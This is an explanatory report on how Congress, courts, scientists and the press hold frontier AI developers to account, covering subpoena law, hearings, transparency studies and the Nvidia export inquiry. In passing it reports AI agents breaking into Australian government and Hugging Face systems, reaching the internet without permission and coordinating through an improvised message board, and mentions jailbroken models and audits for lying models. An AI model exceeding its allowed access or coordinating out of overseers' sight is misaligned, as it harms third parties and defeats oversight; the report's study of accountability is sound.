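# How Congress, courts, scientists and the press hold frontier AI developers to account

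## What does it take to hold an AI developer to account?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. These models are general-purpose, so the same one can write software, summarise a legal file or, with access to a computer, work through a long task as an "agent" that chooses its own steps. About a dozen companies, most of them American or Chinese, build such models, and their decisions about training, testing and release affect people who never chose to deal with them. In 2026, autonomous agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Australian government websites and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, although neither the Australian public nor Hugging Face had any say in how OpenAI ran them (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But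 How Much?*, 2026).

Citizens cannot vote out the head of an AI company as they can a government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens describes political accountability as a chain of delegation. Voters hand power to representatives, who hand much of it to ministers, who hand some of it to civil servants, and each link answers to the one before. The chief executive of an AI company is outside that chain. A board of directors appoints the chief executive and answers to owners or trustees, and the public elects none of them. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but people who aren't customers don't have that option. Outside pressure therefore has to come from institutions that can make a company explain itself, chiefly Congress, the courts, scientists and the press.

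### Which companies count

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are large models that other people use to build many different applications. The definition is relative, so the companies it covers change as the technology does.

In October 2026, models from four companies scored within five points of each other at the top of an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic still led on 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on a different index from the same firm (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*).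 Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic had reached 93 days earlier, and Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Anthropic had reached 177 days earlier. These scores cover only models that the public can use, and the companies may have stronger ones in private.

Other companies compete at or somewhat behind this level. In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, graded nine "leading" developers in its twice-yearly *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. xAI now trades as SpaceXAI, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, list it with OpenAI and Meta among the companies with new models that month. Adding Moonshot and Amazon to the nine gives a reasonable list for late 2026.

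### The four steps of accountability

Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a journalist, a parliament or a court. People often use "accountability" as loose praise for organisations that behave openly and fairly, and Bovens wanted a narrower meaning that would let an observer check whether accountability exists in a given case.

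Holding an AI developer to account takes four steps: facts come out, someone asks questions, someone judges, and a consequence follows. A lawsuit can include all four. Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. If such a case reaches judgment, the company hands over records of the conversations and of its safety tests, and lawyers question its engineers under oath. A judge or jury then decides whether the company did wrong. If it did, the company pays damages or has to change the product.

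Under this definition, openness alone does not make a developer accountable. A developer that publishes a long report on the dangers of its own model has chosen which facts to disclose, and no particular person or body can demand a better answer. For this reason, Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, not a form of it.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some consider reporting and debate sufficient. Bovens requires that a consequence be possible, though not that one actually follow, and he accepts informal ones such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Kun (2025) argues in *Can AI be Accountable?* that there is no accountability without a sanction. He finds the same structure in Magna Carta, which let any four of twenty-five elected barons take a complaint to the king and claim redress, backed by the barons'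 right to use force. The disagreement matters most for the press, which can penalize a developer only by embarrassing it. Embarrassment can hurt a company that needs customers, recruits and investors, but only if those people act on what they read. It is better to count bad publicity as a possible consequence and then check whether it had any effect.

### What each institution can do alone

The four institutions have different powers. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Courts oversee discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Scientists and journalists have neither power.

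| | Bring out facts | Ask questions | Judge | Impose a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Yes, by subpoena if necessary | Yes, in hearings and letters | Yes, in reports and public criticism | Not through a committee alone; new penalties need a law |
| Courts | Yes, once a case reaches discovery | Yes, under oath | Yes, with binding force | Yes, through damages and orders |
| Scientists | In part, by testing models they can reach | Yes, but developers need not answer | Yes, in papers and reviews | Only damage to reputation |
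| Press | In part, through sources, leaks and public records | Yes, but developers need not answer | Yes, in print | Only damage to reputation |

Courts cannot act until someone brings a case, even though they look strongest in the table. In federal court, the plaintiff needs standing, which requires an injury, suffered or imminent, that the court can remedy. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone in particular may therefore never reach a courtroom. Journalists, by contrast, can start work on a rumour, but they have no power over a company that ignores their reporting.

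Usually, one institution uncovers a problem and another has to act on it. Bovens describes how ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose waste but cannot order anyone to stop it, so they depend on a parliament to pressure the minister. Similarly, a newspaper that discovers something about an AI company may need a senator or a plaintiff to pursue it.

Institutions also differ in whom they hold responsible. When dozens of people contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to work out who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Courts often treat the organisation as a single actor, while political bodies tend to summon the person at the top, who may know little about the decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers name a person for every consequential decision before anyone carries it out, so that a later inquiry knows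 whom to ask.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also conclude that, at most AI laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. This is a fair description of scientists and journalists, but it understates the government's power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. Executive agencies can act quickly and without a plaintiff, but whether they do depends on the administration in office.

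### Why outsiders know so little

The company that built a frontier model holds most of the evidence about it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average across 13 companies was 41 in 2025 (40 in the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025)), down from 58 the year before. Part of the fall came from the Stanford team changing the indicators and making several of them stricter. Companies also became less willing to take part. Only 30% of those the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The companies scored disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and what happens once a model is in use. Several, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

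Systems that a company keeps for its own use are even harder for outsiders to see. When a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it and rivals compare it with their own, whatever the developer discloses. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with internal systems, where regulators cannot independently find out which systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. This gap matters in practice because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal training and testing, not from a product.

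Even when a company gives outsiders access, it largely sets the terms. Developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on non-public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Goyal and colleagues write that in the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

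Frontier models also change faster than most inquiries move. Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 between June and December 2026, and a lawsuit can outlast several such versions. A developer can also alter a model that is already on the market without renaming it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine use dated or numbered versions, and seven publish quantitative safety results, but none lets outsiders verify that the model now answering customers is the one described in the safety documents. DeepSeek, for instance, kept the name "deepseek-chat" in continuous service from May 2024 while it replaced the underlying model several times. The study shows that outsiders would have trouble proving undisclosed changes, but it relied on public documents and ordinary customer access, so it cannot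 show how often companies make them.

The remaining obstacle is the difficulty of checking. Six of the nine companies in the same study have terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or that forbid competitive uses in language broad enough to discourage independent tests. A researcher who gets past the terms still needs skill, data and computing power. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much of each an auditor needs by training small neural networks as auditors and varying their size, the number of queries they could make and their access to the internals of the model under examination. More queries and a bigger auditor helped more than internal access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Internal access was decisive in catching a developer that had passed off the response to one input as the response to another, and limited internal access made the crucial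 difference in detecting lies by language models.

The experiments used small purpose-built classifiers and four language models well short of the frontier, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models. The general pattern, though, is that more money and more queries can replace inside access when an auditor is checking fairness and the company is honest, but are a poor substitute when the auditor is checking whether the company has doctored the evidence. For that, the auditor needs access that only the company can give.

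### Changed conduct or changed words

A company can go through all four steps and change little. *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008) proposes judging accountability arrangements by whether they give citizens' representatives control, prevent abuses of power, and help organisations learn. It also describes an "accountability trap", in which people who are inspected often get better at satisfying inspectors without getting better at their jobs. An AI developer in that trap would write better safety documents without making its models safer.

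There is some evidence that AI developers' behaviour does not match their documents. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Its panel of seven experts also judged that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match those companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. The panel's grades are matters of opinion. The changes to the pledges are a better reason for caution, because they show how easily a company can take back a promise that nobody else can enforce.

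A check on a developer should be judged by whether it changed what the company did or only what it said. A company changes what it does when it delays a release, alters a product, pays damages or opens a system to outside testers. An apology, an appearance at a hearing or a new statement of principles is only words until the company acts on it or someone can hold the company to it. Disclosure falls somewhere between, and counts most when the company would have preferred to keep the information private and someone else can use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a real commitment, as opposed to a statement of support, should contain a named person, a date and a number that others can measure. It should also contain a power to stop that someone has used or tested, or else an admission that nobody has.

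Showing that a check caused a change is harder than showing that the change happened. A company that fixes a fault a week after a newspaper story may have begun the repair a month earlier, and often only internal documents or the company's own account can settle the matter. Counting visible changes will also tend to understate what the threat of a penalty achieves because, as Bovens observes, many actors foresee a forum's disapproval and adjust before it comes. If a developer shelves a risky product because its lawyers fear a lawsuit, there is no verdict or headline to count.

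## What can Congress compel an AI company to do?

A congressional committee can compel an AI company to produce documents and testimony, but not to delay a model or change a product. To compel them, the committee needs a subpoena, and members of Congress make most of their demands without one. Congressional investigations consist mostly of informal contacts and voluntary cooperation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff.

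### Requests a company can refuse

The weakest demand is a letter from an individual member of Congress, which a company can legally ignore. But letters put specific questions on the public record, and a refusal to answer can count against the company later if the sender's party gains power. The law firm Morrison Foerster tells clients in *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) that declining to engage is "rarely a sound strategy".

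A committee chair's request is just as voluntary, but a subpoena may follow. In September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face break-in. He also asked for a wide range of internal documents, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Chairs also decide whom to invite to hearings, and executives can decline. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined to testify about chatbots and children, according to the Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *ICYMI*. Altman declined to appear at a 2026 hearing on rogue agents, as Jha (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to Skip Congressional Hearing*. Those who attend have fewer protections than defendants in court. They have no right to present their own evidence or cross-examine other witnesses, and in the House their lawyers may only advise them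 on their constitutional rights.

In a transcribed interview, committee staff question a witness in private and keep a full record. The interview is voluntary, whereas a deposition is compulsory and taken under oath. In the current House, the chair of every standing committee except Rules can order a deposition, and staff lawyers can conduct it without any member present. The Congressional Research Service notes that witnesses may speak more candidly in private than at a public hearing. A committee investigating an AI company can also use depositions to question the engineers who ran a test, not only the chief executive.

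### Why the majority matters

The majority party chairs the committees, and the chairs control hearings and most subpoenas. Most House chairs can issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Senate chairs need the ranking member's consent or a committee vote, except for the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

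Members of the minority party can do little more than ask for testimony. In August 2026, House Democrats who wanted AI executives to testify had to petition the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, for a hearing, according to Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath*. Democrats won both chambers in November, so from 3 January 2027 Democratic committee chairs can issue subpoenas.

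### What limits a subpoena

A valid subpoena creates a legal duty to comply, and the company generally cannot ask a court to block it in advance. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the company has to refuse first and raise its objections when Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. A company can sue earlier if the committee seeks its records from a third party. For example, if a committee subpoenaed a cloud provider for OpenAI's data, OpenAI could sue the provider to stop it from complying.

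The main limit on a congressional demand for information is that it must serve a legislative purpose, a requirement courts interpret broadly. In the 1920s, a Senate committee investigating the Attorney General's failure to prosecute people after the Teapot Dome oil scandal sought testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court held that the senators were really putting the Attorney General on trial, which Congress has no power to do. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), presuming that the senators wanted the testimony to help them legislate because Congress could pass laws about the Justice Department.

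By the same reasoning, a demand for an AI developer's safety records should pass easily, because Congress could plainly legislate on how developers test and contain their models. The committee doesn't need a bill in mind, and courts are reluctant to examine its members' motives.

*Watkins v. United States* (1957) gives companies somewhat stronger grounds for refusing to answer Congress's questions. John Watkins, a union organiser, refused to answer a House committee's questions about other people's past ties to the Communist Party. The Supreme Court overturned his contempt conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions related to its inquiry. It also said that Congress has no power to "expose for the sake of exposure". But the protection is narrow. Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court upheld the conviction of another witness who had defied the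 same committee.

*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) set stricter tests for some congressional subpoenas, but they probably do not apply to subpoenas for a company's own records. House committees had subpoenaed Donald Trump's banks and accounting firm for his personal financial records while he was president. The Court told judges to ask, among other things, whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether the subpoena was broader than necessary. The Congressional Research Service reads these tests as tailored to presidential records. The decision also restated that a committee may not use a subpoena to try someone for a crime, a limit that applies to everyone.

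Witnesses also keep their constitutional rights. Under the Fifth Amendment, an engineer can refuse to give answers that might be incriminating, but a company cannot withhold its logs on that ground because corporations have no such right. Committees must follow their own rules, too. In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Court threw out a contempt conviction because a committee had not properly considered a witness's request to testify in private, as its rules required.

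### Objections that may not work

An AI company cannot count on trade secrecy to defeat a congressional subpoena, because Congress's need for the information can override it. The company may therefore have to hand over safety records even if they reveal how it trains and tests unreleased models.

Attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, is also less secure before Congress than in court. Bopp and Lay (2013) argue that privileges created by judges, unlike constitutional rights, do not apply to Congress. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Protecting Information in Congressional Investigations* that each committee decides which privileges to recognise. A developer that hires lawyers to investigate an accident therefore cannot assume that their findings will stay private.

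A pending lawsuit does not excuse a witness from answering a congressional committee's questions. In *Sinclair v. United States* (1929), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an oil executive for refusing to answer, though he had said he was saving his evidence for the courts. OpenAI could not refuse a committee's questions about chatbot safety just because families are suing it over the same subject.

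Whatever a company hands over may become public. Committees can release documents, quote them at hearings or print them in reports, although releasing testimony from a closed session normally requires a majority vote. Keeping safety logs secret is sometimes justified, because a record of how an agent broke into a system could help someone else do it. A company might reasonably ask the committee to read the logs on its premises or accept a redacted copy.

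A false answer to Congress can be a crime even when the company had no duty to answer. The federal false-statements law covers investigations conducted under a committee's authority, including voluntary interviews. It is less clear whether the law covers answers to a letter from members acting on their own. Lying under oath can also be perjury, a felony, while refusing to comply with a subpoena is a misdemeanour, so an executive with something to hide may face less legal risk by saying nothing than by lying.

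### Three ways to enforce a subpoena

If a company defies a subpoena, Congress can turn to prosecutors, the courts or its own officers. *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey, 2017) describes how each route works.

**Criminal referral.** The committee reports the refusal, and the full House or Senate votes to send the case to a federal prosecutor. A conviction can bring a fine and up to a year in prison. An indictment can come quickly, as in 2021, when a grand jury indicted Stephen Bannon, a former Trump adviser, about three weeks after the House voted to hold him in contempt. Trial and appeals take much longer, and a conviction does not by itself give Congress the documents.

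The bigger problem is that the Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to prosecute. Between 2008 and 2019, the House held current or former executive officials in contempt four times, and the department took none of the cases to a grand jury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Subpoenas*. Those officials each invoked a constitutional privilege, which an AI company could not do on its own behalf. A company is therefore easier to prosecute, but an administration that wants to protect it could still decline.

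Congress can bring a civil suit asking a federal court to order compliance. This route is better suited to getting documents, because a judge can punish continued defiance as contempt of court. The Senate has had a statute for such suits since 1978, which exempts executive officials but not private companies. The House has no equivalent. Its committees have sued successfully, but in 2020 an appeals panel held that the House lacked the right to sue. The full court vacated that ruling when the parties settled, which left the question open.

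Suits to enforce subpoenas against officials have been slow. When the House sought testimony from Harriet Miers, a former White House counsel, almost two years passed between the first subpoena and a settlement. Private parties may have fewer ways to delay. In 2016 the Senate authorised a suit against Carl Ferrer, who ran the classified advertising site Backpage, and won in the district court the same year.

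**Detention by Congress.** Each chamber can also have its sergeant at arms arrest a defiant witness, then hold a hearing and keep the person in custody until they comply or the session ends. The House first used this power in 1795, against two men accused of trying to bribe its members. Neither chamber has used it since the 1930s. In theory it is the fastest route, since an arrest could follow a single vote, but a detained executive would immediately ask a court for release. In *McGrain*, which began with such an arrest, the Supreme Court ruled about three years after the lower court.

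Most disputes end in negotiation because both sides have reasons to avoid these routes. A committee may run out of time, or lose in court and weaken the position of later committees. The company faces legal costs, bad publicity and possible criminal charges against its executives. Threatening contempt can help a committee win concessions. In 2023, House committees obtained concessions from Secretary of State Antony Blinken and FBI director Christopher Wray at about the time they threatened contempt votes, and the Congressional Research Service (2023) concluded that the threats appeared to have contributed, along with other factors. Congress has less leverage over a company, since it does not set the company's budget or confirm its executives.

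### The path of a demand for safety logs

Members of the House minority can ask an AI company for records, but they cannot on their own compel it to hand them over. On 10 August 2026, 29 House Democrats, then in the minority and led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI to publish its logs from the Hugging Face break-in and answer 23 questions within two weeks (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week late. It did not provide the logs, and instead pointed to its own publications and to reports by outside investigators. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. He listed the questions he considered unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission.

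Suppose a House chair makes the same demand in January 2027 and OpenAI resists at every stage. The dates below are estimates based on earlier disputes.

| When | What the committee does | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Adopts its rules and requests the logs, with a two-week deadline | Can refuse |
| February or March | The chair issues a subpoena for specified logs | Must comply, but can object |
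| March to June | Negotiates over redactions and who may read the logs | Likely to offer some material |
| July to September | The committee and then the full House vote on contempt | Faces a possible prosecution |
| Late 2027 | The House sues | Can raise its objections in court |
| 2028 | Waits for a ruling and any appeal | Must comply if the court orders it to and no higher court steps in |
| 3 January 2029 | The House's term ends and its subpoena lapses | Free of the demand unless the next House renews it |

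A cooperative company might hand over the important records by the spring of 2027, while one determined to resist could withhold them for the full two years. The committee needs the company to keep its logs in the meantime. Members in line to become chairs can already ask companies to preserve records, and destroying documents after a committee has subpoenaed them can be contempt.

The committee would then have to interpret what it received. According to Casar's second letter, roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through a message board they improvised on OpenAI's systems. The outside investigators had used AI to help analyse the records and could not rule out errors in the results. A committee's staff would probably need technical help from outside Congress to improve on that analysis.

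## What has congressional oversight of AI companies changed so far?

Between May 2023 and December 2026, congressional committees obtained a good deal of testimony from AI companies but changed little of what the companies do. The largest inquiry, into the leading AI chip designer, Nvidia, began only in November 2026 but has already brought more visible change than earlier oversight. However, press reports prompted the inquiry, and the executive branch made one of the main decisions.

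| Episode | What Congress wanted | What it got | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing with Sam Altman, May 2023 | Advice on regulating AI | A proposal to license powerful models | No licensing law followed |
| House Judiciary subpoenas, 2025 | Records of governments' pressure to remove content | Records and a letter from Alphabet | YouTube offered banned creators a way back |
| Senate hearing on chatbots, September 2025 | Testimony about harm to children | Parents' accounts, but not Mark Zuckerberg's | OpenAI announced protections for teenagers |
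| Classified briefings, April 2026 | Information on models that can hack | Two private briefings | No public sign of a change |
| House cybersecurity hearing, June 2026 | Testimony on frontier models and cyberattacks | Public testimony | No public sign of a change |
| Nvidia inquiry, November and December 2026 | An account of chip sales and smuggling | Two long interviews and a public hearing | A new compliance post, among other measures |

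### Three years of hearings and letters

Altman first testified to Congress on 16 May 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He came voluntarily and recommended a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. Congress never created the agency. His 2023 testimony did not bind him or OpenAI, and two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

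In autumn 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. He and three colleagues published a roadmap in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most questions about regulation to the committees.

The House Judiciary Committee used subpoenas in 2025, but not to investigate the safety of AI models. In February its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed eight technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, for their communications with foreign governments about removing content. In March he sent 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, letters asking whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI, but these were requests rather than subpoenas.

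In September 2025, Alphabet told Jordan that YouTube would allow the return of creators it had banned under its former pandemic and election rules. Alphabet was under subpoena when it made this change, but Jordan was not solely responsible for it. YouTube had already dropped those rules, and it was also defending a lawsuit by Donald Trump over his own suspension, which it settled that month for $24.5 million.

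The same month, parents told Hawley's subcommittee how chatbots had encouraged their children to harm themselves. Hawley had begun looking into chatbots after Reuters reported on Meta's. On the day of the hearing, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and restrict what ChatGPT says to teenagers about sex and suicide. The hearing may have hurried the announcement, but a bereaved family had sued OpenAI three weeks earlier, and the Federal Trade Commission had just ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children.

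### Private briefings on dangerous models

By 2026 committees were also asking about models that can find and exploit security flaws. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Anthropic had already decided to withhold its Mythos Preview model from the public, and OpenAI had already decided to release GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers.

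There is good reason for secrecy here, since details of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers, but it also prevents the public from knowing whether the staff asked hard questions. Committee members attended another briefing that month on "jailbroken" models, which users have manipulated to bypass their safety rules. Afterwards Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said that "Congress is light years behind".

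Ogles chaired a public hearing on frontier AI models on 4 June. Two days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that told three departments to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access. In his opening statement, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), Ogles promised to watch how the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, carried out its part. He also mentioned a joint investigation with the House's China committee into the spread of Chinese models. He set no new requirement for American developers. That month the Commerce Department, acting without Congress, ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

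### The Nvidia inquiry

Nvidia supplies frontier developers and does not compete with the leading ones, so it is an imperfect test of how Congress treats them. It is still the best recent example of what committees can do when both parties want answers.

American export controls bar the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. In November 2026, news organisations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. Three Republican House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang to a closed briefing on 18 November (Constantin, *House chairs ask Jensen Huang to explain reported spy link*, 2026).

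The chairmen wrote again on 12 November, after Huang had left his post. They also asked to hear from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and a senior Commerce Department official, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). Huang agreed to appear on 1 December after Republicans threatened to subpoena him, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify*. His agreement spared the committees the slow process of enforcing a subpoena.

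Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the 253-page record, according to EconoTimes' *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End* (2026). He could not say how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or why it had stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

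Brian Mast, who chairs that committee, accused Jensen Huang of "willful blindness" to security risks, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026). Huang told lawmakers he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy and that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A chief executive may honestly not know one customer's sales figures, but he had weeks to prepare, and Megaspeed was the obvious subject.

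Huang repeatedly said that Teter was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. Teter testified for nine hours the next day, and Mast said afterwards that his testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's, as Paoletto reported in *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (2026). Lotz and Pantazi's *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (2026) includes a more specific account from Andy Kim, a Democratic senator. Kim said Teter had testified that the Commerce Department let him help shape export rules before it issued them, and that he had shared drafts with Chinese companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. If Kim's account is accurate, it may be the inquiry's most important finding, because it concerns how the government wrote the rules as well as whether Nvidia followed them.

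On 3 December, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. In 2025, when he was not under oath, he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them. The same day, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

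Just before the first interview, Nvidia said it would appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to its board, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia Appoints Board-Level Chief Compliance Officer Amid US Export Control Scrutiny* (2026). Huang told the senators that Nvidia had also deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology to help locate its chips, though he conceded that some customers and countries might not accept it. The timing suggests that the inquiry influenced the appointment. It is harder to tell whether Nvidia would have deployed the tracking technology without the inquiry, and neither measure is yet evidence that fewer chips are reaching China.

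The executive branch took the strongest action. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars the company from buying American-made semiconductors, as Revell reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Earlier that month, Axios had reported that some administration officials believed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was delaying action against the company. Journalists, rival officials and members of Congress were all pressing Commerce by then, so the listing can't be credited to any one of them.

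Huang's own penalty ended the same day, when Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him, only days after its chair had said it did not intend to, as Nolan reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). The board said it had received "input from senior levels of the United States government". Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice during his absence. Several Republican committee chairmen objected to the reinstatement, but a committee has no power to remove a chief executive or to stop a president from supporting one.

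On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee authorised its chairman, Tim Scott, to subpoena Lutnick if he fails to testify on 17 December. Nobody audibly opposed the motion, although Republicans control the committee and Lutnick serves a Republican president. Scott and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, also said they were open to subpoenaing Nvidia's entire board. The next day the House chairmen published the transcript of Huang's interview and called for an export-control law before the end of the year (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

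### Do investigations change how companies behave?

Political scientists have better evidence about how congressional hearings affect presidents than about how they affect companies. In *Investigating the President* (2014), Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings held between 1953 and 2006 with opinion polls. They estimated that 20 extra days of hearings in a month lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points, a loss that presidents have reason to avoid.

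Unlike an elected official, a company doesn't need public approval to keep its position, so a bad hearing hurts it only if customers, investors, employees or regulators react. Nvidia's board brought Huang back a week before he was due to testify, which suggests that it worried more about his absence than about his testimony. OpenAI, by contrast, sells to the public, so it had a clear reason to announce protections for teenagers on the day parents testified.

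There is little research on companies, and most of the evidence consists of individual cases like these. Committees choose companies that are already in trouble, so simply comparing them with companies that weren't investigated would be misleading. The chosen companies also tend to face lawsuits, press coverage and agency inquiries at the same time. A convincing study would need similar companies that differed mainly in whether Congress had investigated them, but few companies build frontier models. The evidence so far supports the claim that scrutiny can speed up announcements and compliance measures, but nobody has shown that it reliably makes companies safer.

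### Too few experts

Committees often depend on the companies for the information needed to question them. In Huang's interview, for example, "I don't recall" would have been a much less useful answer if the members had brought Nvidia's sales records for Megaspeed and someone who could interpret them. Questions about how a developer tested a model require even more specialised knowledge.

Congress used to have its own agency for such work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which opened in the early 1970s and wrote about 750 studies on subjects from nuclear war to computer security. It had roughly 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million when a new Republican majority closed it in 1995 to save money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that does some of the same work.

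The executive branch is short of experts too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had an operating budget of $15 million in mid-2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do its work under Trump's AI action plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. In the same article, Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute said less than 1% of people with AI doctorates go into government.

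CAISI's budget is smaller than the Office of Technology Assessment's was three decades ago, even before adjusting for inflation. The two bodies had different jobs, but the comparison gives some idea of how little the government spends on understanding AI. Congress sets CAISI's funding, so it could fix part of this without agreeing on any rules for developers.

### Lobbying and election money

AI companies have been spending more to influence Congress. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates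 who want stronger AI safeguards.

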